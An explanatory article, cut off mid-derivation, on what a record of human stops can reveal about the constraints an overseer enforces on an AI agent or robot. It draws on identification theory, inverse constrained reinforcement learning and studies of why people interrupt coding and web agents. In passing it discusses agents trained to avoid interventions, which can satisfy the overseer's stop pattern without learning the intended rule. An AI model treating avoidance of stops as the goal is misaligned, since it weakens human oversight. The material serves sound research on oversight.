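# What a record of human stops can and cannot reveal about an overseer's constraints

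## What is constraint inference from stops, and what does it mean to identify a constraint?

Constraint inference from stops is the problem of using a record of when a person stopped an AI agent or robot to work out what it must not do. That person, the overseer, watches the agent and can press a button to stop it, but gives no reason for doing so. The agent tries to infer the rule behind the presses from both the situations where the overseer pressed the button and those where the overseer let it continue, so that it can follow the rule in situations the overseer has not yet seen.

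Different rules can produce the same stops. Someone who halts a delivery robot at the top of a staircase may object to the stairs, to the robot's speed, or to the wet floor it crossed a second earlier. Robotics researchers have mostly responded by training a system that settles on one rule. Econometricians, who face the same problem in surveys and market data, instead describe the whole set of explanations that fit and see what that set already rules out. They call the underlying question identification.

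### States, runs and forbidden regions

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting and collecting reward. A state is a description of the situation at one moment, such as a robot's position and speed. An action is something the agent can do in a state. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, either an action or a probability for each action. An agent that follows a policy from some starting state produces a trajectory, $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots$, and a run is one such trajectory from start to end. In the standard model, the Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the present state, the action and chance.

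A constraint limits what the agent may do regardless of the reward on offer. The usual formalism attaches a cost to each state-action pair and limits the agent's expected total cost. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes soft constraints from hard ones. A soft constraint sets the limit above the minimum, so an occasional costly visit is tolerable if the average stays low. A hard constraint sets the limit at the minimum, normally zero, so no run may incur any cost. It therefore defines a forbidden region, the set of states or state-action pairs that the agent must never enter. Stops fit hard constraints best, because a soft constraint limits an average, which no single visit can break, and so a halt at one particular moment would be hard to interpret.

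Most research on constraint inference uses demonstrations rather than stops. In the work that Liu and colleagues survey, an expert performs the task while respecting unwritten rules. If the expert takes a detour when a shorter path was available, the algorithm infers that something on the shorter path was off limits. This inference requires knowing the expert's goal. Liu and colleagues point out that different combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations, and that the algorithms avoid this problem by assuming that the reward is observable. Demonstrations also require a human who can operate the machine, whereas a person only has to recognise trouble to stop it.

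*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) gives what is probably the cleanest formal version of learning from stops. Some unknown set of states is unsafe. The robot follows a fixed policy until it reaches a goal, runs out of time, or enters the unsafe set, in which case a person watching ends the run. Runs the person ended count as unsafe and all others as safe, and the last state of each ended run is recorded as an error state. From these error states, which can be few, the method computes a region that will contain at least a chosen share of the error states the same policy reaches in future. The guarantee holds only for that policy, and it does not cover parts of the unsafe set that the policy never reaches, because they contribute no error states.

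Even here, the link between the forbidden region and a stop depends on the person overseeing. Feldman and colleagues let the observer end a run when a crash looks imminent, so the learned region reflects that observer's caution. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) represents the overseer as a function $\phi(s,a)$, the probability of a stop when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. A perfectly prompt and reliable overseer has $\phi = 1$ inside the forbidden region and $\phi = 0$ outside it. Real overseers look away, hesitate and make mistakes. The overseer model is the assumed rule that connects the forbidden region to the stops, including these lapses, and every inference from stops needs one.

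### Where learning from stops came from

Reinforcement learning has long used rules for ending a run early. In the classic exercise of balancing a pole on a cart, a trial ends as soon as the pole tips past a fixed angle that a programmer chose. Later work let a watching human decide when to stop.

In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched an agent play three slowed-down Atari games for four and a half hours and blocked every action that would have led to an outcome the researchers had defined as catastrophic. The catastrophes were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner. These were strictly blocks rather than stops, because the person substituted a safe action and play continued. The system labelled each state-action pair as blocked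 or not blocked and trained a classifier to imitate the person. The classifier then took over at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours. It let through no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where the catastrophes were more varied, deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 but did not reach zero, because the agent found situations that the classifier misjudged.

*Mo' States Mo' Problems* (Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa, 2019) studies emergency stops, or e-stops, which end the run. A supervisor triggers one whenever the agent leaves a "support set" of states related to where an expert would go, and the agent receives no further reward in that episode. The paper favors e-stops partly because they are natural for people to operate, as with large red buttons, and so perhaps less noisy than ratings or corrections. The stops are meant to speed up learning, since an agent that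 never has to explore most of the state space needs far fewer trials. The paper proves that if the stops remove only states the expert never visits, the best remaining policy does at least as well as the expert. If they also remove states the expert occasionally visits, the loss is at most the episode length times the summed probabilities of those visits, with reward per step between 0 and 1. A state outside the support set may be harmless but useless for the task, and a stop there looks the same as a stop at a forbidden state.

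Neither project needed to identify the rule behind the interventions. Imitating the blocks, or learning faster because of the stops, was enough. Pronovost and colleagues argue that methods that train an agent to avoid interventions assume that the interventions determine the desired behaviour, which in many practical settings they do not. In their simulated lunar lander, the supervisor intervenes only when the lander descends too fast near the ground, so an agent can avoid every intervention by landing gently or by never going near the ground. How many policies avoid intervention depends on when the overseer intervenes. Only one does if the overseer intervenes on any action other than the best one, but a great many do if the overseer guards against a single bad state-action pair.

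### A robot in six corridors

For example, a robot can enter six corridors, A to F. The overseer regards some of them as off limits, and these make up the forbidden region, but the robot does not know which they are. The robot has made two runs so far.

| Run | Corridors entered, in order | What the overseer did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | let the run finish |
| 2 | A, C, D | stopped it at D |

The robot has never entered E or F. For now, we assume that the overseer watches every run, stops every violation, and stops for no other reason. The overseer's only imperfection is that it may react one step late, so a stop at D could be a response to the robot entering D or to it entering C just before. Run 1 continued long enough after B for a late stop to have occurred.

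The delay is realistic. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) found that delays arose naturally when human experts supervised a learning agent. Sometimes the expert did not react in time, or saw the agent drifting and waited to see if it would recover. In the paper's model, the overseer adds up the agent's errors over a window of recent steps and intervenes once the sum passes a threshold. A distracted overseer has a high threshold and intervenes late. The longer the delay, the more states pass before the intervention, some of them fine, and the harder it becomes to tell which of them caused it. The paper eases the problem by asking the expert afterwards roughly how late the intervention was, but the robot in the corridors has no such estimate.

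### Identification

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, traces the formal idea of identification to a thought experiment that the economist Tjalling Koopmans proposed in 1949. Koopmans asked what a researcher could conclude from knowing the exact probability distribution of the observations, which is the most that unlimited data could reveal. If a question remains open even with that knowledge, a larger sample cannot settle it.

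Let $\varphi$ be everything one could learn from unlimited amounts of the kind of data at hand, and $\theta$ be what one wants to know. In *The Identification Zoo*, Lewbel (2018) calls $\theta$ point identified if the model and $\varphi$ together determine it uniquely. The model is the full set of assumptions about how the data came about, including how someone collected and measured them. Lewbel stresses that identification always requires a model, even in a pure experiment.

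These econometric works do not discuss human stops, so what follows extends them and depends on the assumptions in the overseer model. The data are records of where the robot went and where the human did or did not stop it. The unknown is the forbidden region $R$. An explanation of the record pairs a region $R$ with an overseer model $m$ from the class being considered. Given the robot's policy and surroundings, which are assumed known, each pair implies a probability $P_{R,m}(x)$ for every possible record $x$.

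Two explanations are observationally equivalent if they give every possible record the same probability, that is, if $P_{R,m}(x) = P_{R',m'}(x)$ for all $x$. This is the definition that Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in *Identification*, state for economic models. No record of this kind can favour one such explanation over the other. The identified set then contains every region that can account for the true distribution of records, $P^*$, with the help of some admissible overseer model:

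$$\mathcal{I} = \{\, R : P_{R,m} = P^* \text{ for some admissible } m \,\}.$$

The forbidden region is point identified if $\mathcal{I}$ has one member. It is partially identified if $\mathcal{I}$ has several members but excludes some of the regions that were possible at the outset. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, calls a set of this kind a "sharp identification region". An outer region is easier to compute, but it may contain other values in addition to those in the sharp region. A robot that relies on an outer region may therefore treat a corridor as uncertain when the data are enough to determine whether it is forbidden.

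An agent can often answer the question it needs answered without knowing the whole region. Dufour and Hsiao call a function of the unknown identifiable if all observationally equivalent explanations give it the same value, and the answer to "is corridor B forbidden?" is such a function. A state is surely allowed if every member of the identified set allows it, surely forbidden if every member forbids it, and undetermined if some members allow it and others forbid it.

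For most of the twentieth century, by Manski's account, researchers treated identification as a yes-or-no matter. If the data did not single out one value, they added assumptions until they got one. One exception was Ragnar Frisch, who in 1934 derived bounds on the slope of a regression line when the explanatory variable contains measurement error. A systematic programme began only around 1990, largely with Manski's own work. Researchers following it start with the data and as few assumptions as possible and work out the set of possible values (or, for a single number, the lowest and highest). They then add assumptions one at a time, reporting how much each shrinks the set. Stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility". In the corridor example, the robot's confidence about A and B depends on the strong assumption that the overseer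 stops every violation.

### What more runs can and cannot settle

Sampling uncertainty comes from having seen only some of the runs that the process could generate, and it shrinks as runs accumulate. Identification uncertainty remains even after infinitely many runs. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, notes that collecting more data of the same kind cannot solve an identification problem, which requires stronger assumptions or a new way of sampling that yields different data. In an earlier lecture, *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, Manski (2006) illustrated this with a person and their image in a mirror, which move almost at the same moment. Someone who only watches them move cannot tell whether the image causes the person to move, the image reflects the person, or both respond to something else. Answering that takes some knowledge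 of optics, even for someone who has watched a million people in front of a million mirrors.

Corridors E and F are a clear example of identification uncertainty. If the robot keeps to its two routes, its runs will give no information about E or F, no matter how many it makes.

The stop at D is less straightforward, and the kind of uncertainty it involves depends on the overseer model. Suppose the overseer randomly reacts either immediately or one step late, with equal probability. Then about half of all runs along the second route will end at C if C is forbidden, and none will if it is allowed. The robot can find out which is true by repeating the route, because the chance of getting past a forbidden C ten times in a row is one in 1,024. In this case the doubt about C is sampling uncertainty, which a few more runs would nearly eliminate.

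Now suppose the overseer is either always prompt or always one step late, and the robot does not know which. A prompt overseer who forbids D and a late overseer who forbids C would both end every such run at D. The two explanations are observationally equivalent on these routes, so repeating the runs cannot distinguish them.

In practice an agent faces both kinds of uncertainty at once, as do the decision makers in *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified* (Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide, 2023). The corridor example leaves out sampling uncertainty by giving the overseer the fixed habit. Repeating the two runs would then give the same results however many times it was done, so every question they leave open about the six corridors is a question of identification.

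## Which forbidden regions fit a given record of stops?

A forbidden region fits a record if an overseer enforcing that region could have produced exactly those stops. To find the regions that fit, we can divide the state space into cells (the corridors in the running example) and give each cell $z$ a label $O(z)$, which is 1 if the cell is forbidden and 0 if it is allowed. Each way of labeling the cells defines one region, so $G$ cells give $2^G$ possible regions.

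### Stops as constraints on labels

Take the overseer assumed for the corridors, who stops every violation and nothing else, but allow a delay of up to $d$ steps. If this ideal overseer lets a run finish, every cell on it is allowed, provided the run lasted long enough for a late stop to arrive:

$$\sum_{z \in \text{run}} O(z) = 0.$$

A stop is less specific. The violation happened somewhere in the last $d+1$ cells, which form a window $W$, so at least one cell in the window is forbidden:

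$$\sum_{z \in W} O(z) \ge 1.$$

Cells that the robot entered before the window are allowed, because a violation there would have ended the run sooner.

Six corridors give $2^6 = 64$ possible forbidden regions. Run 1 went through A and B and finished, so $O(A) = O(B) = 0$, which leaves 16. In run 2 the overseer halted the robot at D and may have been one step late, so the window is {C, D} and $O(C) + O(D) \ge 1$. This removes the four regions that contain neither C nor D. Each of the remaining 12 consists of {C}, {D} or {C, D} combined with one of the four subsets of {E, F}.

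| Corridor | Forbidden in how many of the 12 regions | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | surely allowed |
| B | 0 | surely allowed |
| C | 8 | undetermined |
| D | 8 | undetermined |
| E | 6 | undetermined |
| F | 6 | undetermined |

The counts are not probabilities, because nothing so far makes the 12 regions equally likely. Since the overseer is either always prompt or always one step late, repeating the two routes would rule out none of the 12 regions. The counts would therefore stay the same, and the 12 regions are the identified set.

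No particular cell is surely forbidden, even though the overseer certainly forbids at least one. With these two kinds of constraint, a cell is surely forbidden only if some window contains it and other runs have shown every other cell in that window to be allowed. If the robot had once passed through C and finished its run, D would be surely forbidden. An unvisited cell is never surely allowed, because adding it to a region that fits always gives another region that fits. The set of regions that fit therefore has one largest member, {C, D, E, F}, but two smallest ones, {C} and {D}, so even picking the smallest region would not identify a single region here.

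### Why a verdict on each corridor is not enough

Storing only the table's last column loses information about which regions fit the record. Written as worst-case bounds, that column puts the labels of A and B at 0 and those of the other four corridors between 0 and 1. Each bound is correct and none can be tightened, but together they permit 16 regions, including the four in which C and D are both allowed, which the record excludes. The list of bounds is therefore an outer region in Molinari's sense.

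The table omits the fact that C and D cannot both be allowed. A route through C and D must break the overseer's rule, whereas a route through E and F may be allowed. Someone looking only at the table would see two undetermined corridors on each route and treat the routes alike. The record also shows that between one and four corridors are forbidden, while the separate bounds allow anywhere from zero to four. An agent should therefore keep the constraint from each stop, which takes one line of memory, as well as the status of each cell.

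### Unsafe examples from paths not taken

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) uses the same two constraints for a robot that learns from demonstrations and never observes a violation. A demonstrator completes tasks, such as getting from a start to a goal, while minimizing a cost function and staying out of an unsafe set. The robot knows the cost function, the dynamics, its control limits, and the start and goal, but not the unsafe set.

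As with an expert's detour, any trajectory that satisfies all the known requirements at a lower cost than the demonstration must break the unknown constraint, so it serves as an unsafe example. The method finds such trajectories by hit-and-run sampling. It starts from one lower-cost trajectory, picks a random direction in the space of trajectories, moves a random distance that keeps the cost below the demonstration's, and repeats. In the long run, the samples spread evenly over all the lower-cost trajectories.

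The method then solves an integer program, a problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers:

$$\text{find } O(z_1), \ldots, O(z_G) \in \{0,1\} \text{ such that}$$

$$\sum_{z \in \xi} O(z) = 0 \ \text{ for each demonstration } \xi, \qquad \sum_{z \in \xi'} O(z) \ge 1 \ \text{ for each cheaper trajectory } \xi'.$$

The program usually has many solutions, each an unsafe set that explains the demonstrations. Listing them all could require searching every combination of labels. To find the cells that all solutions mark unsafe, the method instead sets one cell at a time to 0 (safe) and checks whether the program still has a solution. If it doesn't, that cell must be unsafe. This takes at most $G$ checks, which can run in parallel.

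Chou and colleagues call the surviving candidates a version space, the machine-learning term for all hypotheses consistent with the examples so far. An unsafe trajectory with $n$ cells of unknown status rules out only the candidate regions that contain none of those cells, a fraction $2^{-n}$ of the regions that the safe runs leave open. With ten unknown cells, that is about one in a thousand. The method therefore also samples trajectories that differ from the demonstration at a single point. The violation must then be at that point, so the example can halve the version space. For stops, $n$ depends on the overseer's delay. A prompt overseer gives windows of one cell, and each extra step of possible delay can add another unknown cell.

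#### The grid experiment

Chou and colleagues show this on a 5 × 5 grid in which a robot can move to any of the eight neighbouring cells and is meant to take the shortest path. The unsafe set is U-shaped. With 25 cells, there are $2^{25}$, or about 33.6 million, candidate unsafe sets before any demonstration. They counted how many candidates remained as they added demonstrations, with and without the shorter trajectories.

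| Demonstrations | Candidates left, safe paths only | Candidates left, safe and unsafe paths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33,554,432 | 33,554,432 |
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The four demonstrations cover 17 cells and leave eight uncovered. Given only the safe paths, any of the $2^8 = 256$ subsets of those eight could be the unsafe set. The unsafe paths show that six of the eight are forbidden, but only that at least one of the other two is, which leaves three candidates: one cell, the other, or both. This is the same ambiguity as between corridors C and D.

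More demonstrations would not resolve the ambiguity between the two cells. For any start and goal, every path shorter than the demonstration goes through both cells or neither. This is because the cost function counts only distance, which gives the robot no reason to go through one cell without the other.

#### How much of a constraint is learnable

The paper also proves that if the robot moves at most a distance $\Delta x$ per step, the method can show a state to be unsafe only if it lies within $\Delta x$ of the edge of the unsafe set. To identify one state of an unsafe trajectory as unsafe, the method must first establish that all the others are safe. The state just before it is then safe, so the unsafe state is at most one step inside the boundary. In continuous time the step length shrinks to zero, so the method can learn only the boundary.

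In practice the method often recovers less than this shell. If the demonstrator is minimizing path length, a demonstration that runs straight past an obstacle yields no shorter trajectories to compare it with. In one experiment, the method could not confirm that the parts of the set near its long straight edges were unsafe, because no shorter path had just one state there. Restrictive dynamics have a similar effect, since there are no alternatives to sample if only one sequence of controls leads from start to goal.

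### When the overseer supplies the unsafe examples

With a stop, the robot relies on an observation instead of reasoning about lower-cost trajectories, so it no longer needs to know what the demonstrator was trying to achieve or how well they were doing it. This helps because people are not perfect optimisers. If a demonstration may cost up to a fraction $\delta$ more than the best safe trajectory, then only trajectories that cost less than the demonstration's cost divided by $1 + \delta$ are certain to be unsafe. Chou and colleagues had this problem when people steered a simulated car around a box and between trees. They treated a trajectory as certainly unsafe if it cost less than 90% of the demonstration, and as unsafe with a probability that fell steadily to zero between 90% and 100%. The error was higher than in any of their other experiments. The constraint from a stop doesn't involve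 a cost function, so it doesn't depend on how close to optimal the person was.

The drawback is that the robot must do something worth stopping, at least in simulation, and each stop yields only one unsafe example, while a single safe demonstration can yield thousands. Recent work has made learning from demonstrations less demanding. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) learn the dynamics from the demonstrations, then use the learned model to generate nearby trajectories with higher reward, which serve as synthetic violations. Nobody has to carry out an unsafe run or write down the robot's equations of motion. But the method trains one neural network to represent the constraint, so it returns a single candidate rather than the version space.

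Stops can also answer some questions that demonstrations cannot. In the 5 × 5 grid, the robot could enter one of the two ambiguous cells and see whether the overseer reacted. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) gives another example, in which an expert drives through a forest without hitting trees. The failure set consists of the states in which the car has hit a tree. The backward reachable tube also includes every position and speed from which a crash is unavoidable. Qadri and colleagues prove that safe demonstrations cannot distinguish the two. Any driver who enters the tube will hit a tree, so the drivers who never hit a tree are exactly those who stay out of the tube, and the best policies are the same under either constraint.

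Suppose an overseer watches the car in simulation and halts it only at the moment of impact. The car passes through the rest of the tube without a stop, so the record, corrected for the overseer's delay, shows that those states are not themselves forbidden. An agent that only learns to avoid stops loses this information. Pronovost and colleagues point out that stop-avoiding policies exclude any action that leads to states where a stop is inevitable, even if the action itself never triggers one. Such an agent would avoid the whole tube, whichever set the overseer had in mind.

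An overseer who halts the car before impact also blurs the distinction, and people do tend to anticipate. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, model the probability of a stop in state $s$ as

$$P(\text{stop} \mid s, \pi) = 1 - \exp\Big(-\alpha\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s, \pi\Big]\Big),$$

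where $c$ measures danger, $\pi$ is the policy that the overseer believes the agent is following, and larger values of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ mean a more cautious overseer. The sum runs over the future, so a stop can come before the agent has done anything wrong. The researchers asked 100 volunteers when, if at all, they would interrupt an agent in recorded videos. In three of the four videos for which they plot the results, the model's stop times came close to the median human ones for at least one setting of $\gamma$.

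If the overseer anticipates, the window must extend forward to include cells the robot never reached. For example, if D leads into E, the overseer might have stopped the robot at D to keep it out of E. The constraint then becomes $O(C) + O(D) + O(E) \ge 1$, and 14 regions fit instead of 12. The two new regions are {E} and {E, F}. In both cases, the overseer stopped the robot before it entered the forbidden region.

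Many learning systems drop the "at least one" constraint entirely. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) describes a system that collects judgments on whole trajectories, which are easier to collect than judgments on single states, and then has to decide which states were responsible for a bad judgment. It treats this as a classification problem over individual states with noisy labels. That makes the problem efficient to solve, but the labelling errors here are systematic. In the corridors, labelling both C and D as bad would be wrong about one of them in eight of the 12 regions, and more runs along the same route would repeat the error.

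### Sets of costs and sets of rewards

Researchers who study demonstrations have also characterised whole sets of explanations, usually as sets of cost functions. Yue, Li and Liu (*Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, 2024) aim to recover such a set because the demonstrations do not determine one exact constraint. They call a cost function feasible if the expert's policy is optimal once that cost applies, and they keep only the feasible costs that penalise as few state-action pairs as possible. The resulting set is simple to describe if the constraint is hard, or if it is soft and the expert always takes the same action in the same state.

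The description uses advantages. The reward advantage of an action is the extra reward from taking it once and then following the expert, compared with following the expert throughout. The cost advantage is the same comparison for cost. A cost function belongs to the set if it meets these conditions at every state-action pair:

| The expert's behaviour | Reward advantage | Required cost advantage |
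|---|---|---|
| sometimes takes the action | any | zero |
| never takes the action | positive | positive |
| never takes the action | zero or negative | zero or negative |

The middle row uses the same reasoning as the argument about trajectories that do better than the expert's. If an action would have brought more reward and the expert never takes it, the action must be off limits. This singles out the forbidden action, rather than showing only that at least one part of a trajectory is forbidden, because the agent departs from the expert's policy for one step and then returns to behaviour known to be safe. Singling it out requires knowing what the expert would do in every state, which a record of stops does not show.

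Under a hard constraint, the feasible cost set contains infinitely many cost functions but only one forbidden region. The expert incurs no cost, so an action's cost advantage is just its own cost. The table therefore fixes which pairs have a positive cost (those in the middle row) and leaves open only how large that cost is. The forbidden region is unique because of the last row, which comes from the decision to penalise as little as possible. The expert's behaviour doesn't determine those pairs, because an expert has no reason to take an unrewarding action whether or not it is forbidden. Without that decision, every pair in the last row would be undetermined, as E and F are.

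All of this assumes that the reward is known. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the reverse problem, in which the constraint is known and the reward is not. They show that the constraint makes the reward harder to recover whenever the expert's behaviour is right at the constraint's limit, in which case the constraint is called active.

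The smallest example has one state and two actions. The first action gives a reward of 0 and the second gives 2, and the expert also gets a bonus for keeping its choices random. Without a constraint, the expert would choose the second action 88% of the time. A constraint caps this at 75%, so the expert chooses it exactly 75% of the time. An observer who ignored the constraint would wrongly infer that the second action is worth about 1.10 more than the first. An observer who knew about the cap could conclude only that the difference is at least 1.10. It could be 2 or 200, since the expert would choose the second action 75% of the time in either case.

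Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove more generally that, with this kind of randomness bonus and no active constraints, an observer can recover the reward up to potential shaping. Potential shaping adjusts the reward without ever changing which policy is best in that environment. Each active constraint adds a direction in which the reward can grow without affecting the expert's behaviour. They also show that the observer must recover the reward up to a constant to guarantee that it gives the right behaviour under slightly different dynamics and arbitrary new limits.

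If the expert was obeying the constraint while the robot learned the reward, many rewards will fit the expert's behavior. This is a problem for any method that infers unsafe paths from a learned reward, because those rewards may differ on which untaken paths were better than the one the expert took. Some untaken paths would then be evidence of a constraint under one reward but not under another.

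### What a stop hides

A stop also ends the run, so the robot learns nothing about the cells that lay ahead. If it had been heading from D to E and F, it would know no more about those corridors than before the run. This truncation is systematic rather than random, because the unobserved cells are the ones behind forbidden cells.

Suppose that D is forbidden, that the only way into E is through D, and that the overseer is prompt. Every run towards E then ends at D, so the record is the same whether or not E is forbidden, and no change of policy can reveal which is true. In the original example, by contrast, E was undetermined only because the robot had not gone there. A thin forbidden wall and a solid forbidden block also produce identical records if the robot can reach the inside of the block only by crossing the wall.

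Truncation limits what we can learn from stops, and Chou and colleagues' theorem gives a similar limit for demonstrations. Under an ideal overseer, a cell is surely forbidden only if it is the one cell in some window whose status is still open. The robot entered it from a cell that is surely allowed, assuming that the run did not begin in a forbidden cell. Stops can therefore show that a cell is forbidden only if it is at most one step inside the forbidden region. A slow overseer lets the robot go further in, but its stops don't show whether the deeper cells are forbidden. If the overseer always reacts one step late and forbids C, the run will end at D whether or not D is forbidden, so {C} and {C, D} both remain among the 12.

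The formal models of stops differ in how they handle truncation. In Feldman and colleagues' setup, no run contains more than one error state. Saunders and colleagues' blocking scheme for Atari games avoids most of the problem because play continued after each block, but the agent never saw what the blocked action would have led to.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) interprets an emergency stop as a preference for staying put over letting the run continue. The paper studies unknown rewards rather than forbidden regions, but it reaches a similar limit. A stop gives information only about the features of states and actions on that one trajectory. Even unlimited stops leave a strictly larger set of rewards that fit than unlimited comparisons, in which a person says which of any two trajectories is better. Stops can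 still be more useful when feedback is scarce. In a grid world with lava, randomly chosen stops led to better policies than randomly chosen comparisons, because the stops clustered at the edge of the lava while most pairs of trajectories hardly differed in how much lava they touched.

Their model assumes that the learner knows how the run would have continued. In a real record, the stop prevented that continuation, so the learner would have to predict it. An error in the prediction would change which rewards appear to fit. The window constraint for an ideal overseer needs no such prediction because it refers only to cells the robot entered. If the overseer may have been anticipating the robot's moves, the window depends on where the robot was heading or where the overseer thought it was heading.

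## What can a stop mean besides a broken constraint?

The count of 12 regions for the corridor record assumes that the overseer stops the robot only for violations. Suppose corridor D has thick carpet, which always slows the robot to a crawl. An impatient overseer who forbids nothing, but stops the robot whenever it crawls, would end every run along the second route at D. So would an overseer who forbids D and never stops the robot for being slow. The two explanations are observationally equivalent on the robot's two routes, although the impatient overseer has a smaller forbidden region (here an empty one) and an extra motive for stopping.

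This trade-off between region and overseer model is general. Take a prompt overseer who misses nothing, and let $S$ be the states in which this person would halt the robot for some reason other than a violation. The overseer then halts the robot in exactly the states

$$H = R \cup S,$$

and only $H$ is visible in the record. Any subset of $H$ could be the forbidden region, with $S$ making up the difference, so $k$ states that always bring a stop leave $2^k$ possibilities.

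In the corridor example, if the overseer might have stopped run 2 out of impatience, the four regions that allow both C and D become possible again. That leaves the same 16 regions as after run 1, so the stop in run 2 rules out nothing. Run 1 is as informative as before, because an extra motive for stopping a run cannot explain why the overseer did not stop it.

If someone gave the robot better wheels, the impatient overseer would let it through D, but the strict one would still stop it.

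### Why people interrupt agents

The largest body of evidence on people's motives for stopping comes from software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands while the user watches. Anthropic had its AI model, Claude, read a sample of 500,000 interruptions in context and group them by apparent reason. The last column below adds a judgement on whether each reason could involve a forbidden action.

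| Reason Claude assigned | Share | Could the agent have broken a rule? |
|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | Yes, if the correction concerned something off limits |
| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% | Only if "excessive" meant overstepping the task |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% | No |
| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing or deployment | 7% | Yes, if that step was reserved for the user |
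| The user changed the requirements mid-task | 5% | Not when the agent acted |

These reasons cover 68% of the interruptions, and the list is not exhaustive. Even if every label is right, only the 12% in the third and fifth rows clearly involved no broken rule, so the share prompted by a broken rule could be anywhere from 0 to 88%.

The labels are also less reliable than the sample size suggests. Privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from checking them against the underlying sessions. When a user gave no explanation, Claude had to guess the motive from context, which is the same problem an agent faces after a stop. The labels therefore depend on a model of the overseer that nobody has written down. The data also cover only one product, used mostly for programming.

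In the same study, experienced users interrupted the agent more often than newer ones. The rate was about 5% of turns for users with around 10 sessions and about 9% for more experienced users, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent. The share of sessions in which users let the agent act without approving each step also rose, from roughly 20% among newer users to over 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers vet each action beforehand, which leaves little to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. It adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and that the default settings push newcomers towards approving each step.

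Any of these explanations could hold even if the users' rules had not changed. But an agent that assumed a single fixed model of the overseer would attribute the extra stops to a larger forbidden region.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar interruption rate in an independent set of logs, covering almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had chosen to publish their work with coding agents. The developers interrupted 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7%, according to labels from a language model, they objected without interrupting, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. They objected this way about ten times as often as they interrupted, so even a person who is watching and unhappy often does not stop the agent. These developers were early adopters, and other users may behave differently.

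People stop web agents for other reasons too. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), participants stepped in when the agent made a mistake, got stuck in a loop, or misread a preference they had never fully stated. They also took over to handle captchas and awkward menus. Some stopped the agent before it had done anything wrong, particularly when earlier errors had already made them repeat the task, so these stops reflected what happened in a previous run.

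#### Takeovers after stalled progress

There is less evidence from robotics, but it is more closely measured. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people supervise a simulated robot arm as it learned three manipulation tasks, over 24 runs and about 200,000 time steps in total. Participants could take over the controls whenever they chose, so their interventions were takeovers rather than halts.

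To see what set off the takeovers, the researchers trained a reference policy for each task and a value function $V^*$, which estimates how close a state is to success. They first compared the value of the robot's action with that of the best available action. If people were reacting to bad actions, the robot's actions should have compared worse at the moments of takeover. In fact the ratio was nearly the same with and without a takeover. The clearer difference was in progress over the previous $k$ steps,

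$$V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t-k}).$$

Takeovers tended to follow a stretch in which the value had levelled off or fallen.

An overseer model of the form $\phi(s,a)$, in which the chance of a stop depends only on the present state and action, does not account for how long the robot has been waiting. A person may let a gripper hover over a can for two seconds but take over after twenty. This can happen without any forbidden state on the trajectory, in which case extending the window further back will not find a violation.

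The researchers also tested how well each rule predicted interventions in data they had held back.

| Rule for predicting an intervention | Share of predictions that were right | Share of interventions it caught |
|---|---|---|
| Recent progress has stalled | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| The current action is bad | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Random, at the observed rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |

Stalled progress was the better predictor, but more than four in five of its predictions were still wrong. People's corrections were also unreliable evidence, because the human's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of them, according to the reference value function.

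The experiment's design may partly explain its main finding. Teegavarapu and colleagues describe participants as intervening when they judged the robot unsuccessful or its progress insufficient. If the instructions used similar terms, we would expect takeovers after a stall. The tasks also had no forbidden region, so the study shows that people will intervene when nothing is off limits, but not how often they would intervene over poor performance while also enforcing a rule.

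### Bounds when the overseer makes mistakes

If the errors have known limits, the stop rate still narrows down how often the agent breaks the rule. The following calculation applies the econometricians' worst-case method to stops. Let $p$ be the share of watched runs that contain a violation (an unwatched run cannot be stopped at all). Let $\alpha$ be the false-stop rate, the share of runs without a violation that the overseer stops anyway, and let $\beta$ be the miss rate, the share of runs with a violation that the overseer lets finish. The overall stop rate is then

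$$s = p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\alpha.$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{s-\alpha}{1-\alpha-\beta},$$

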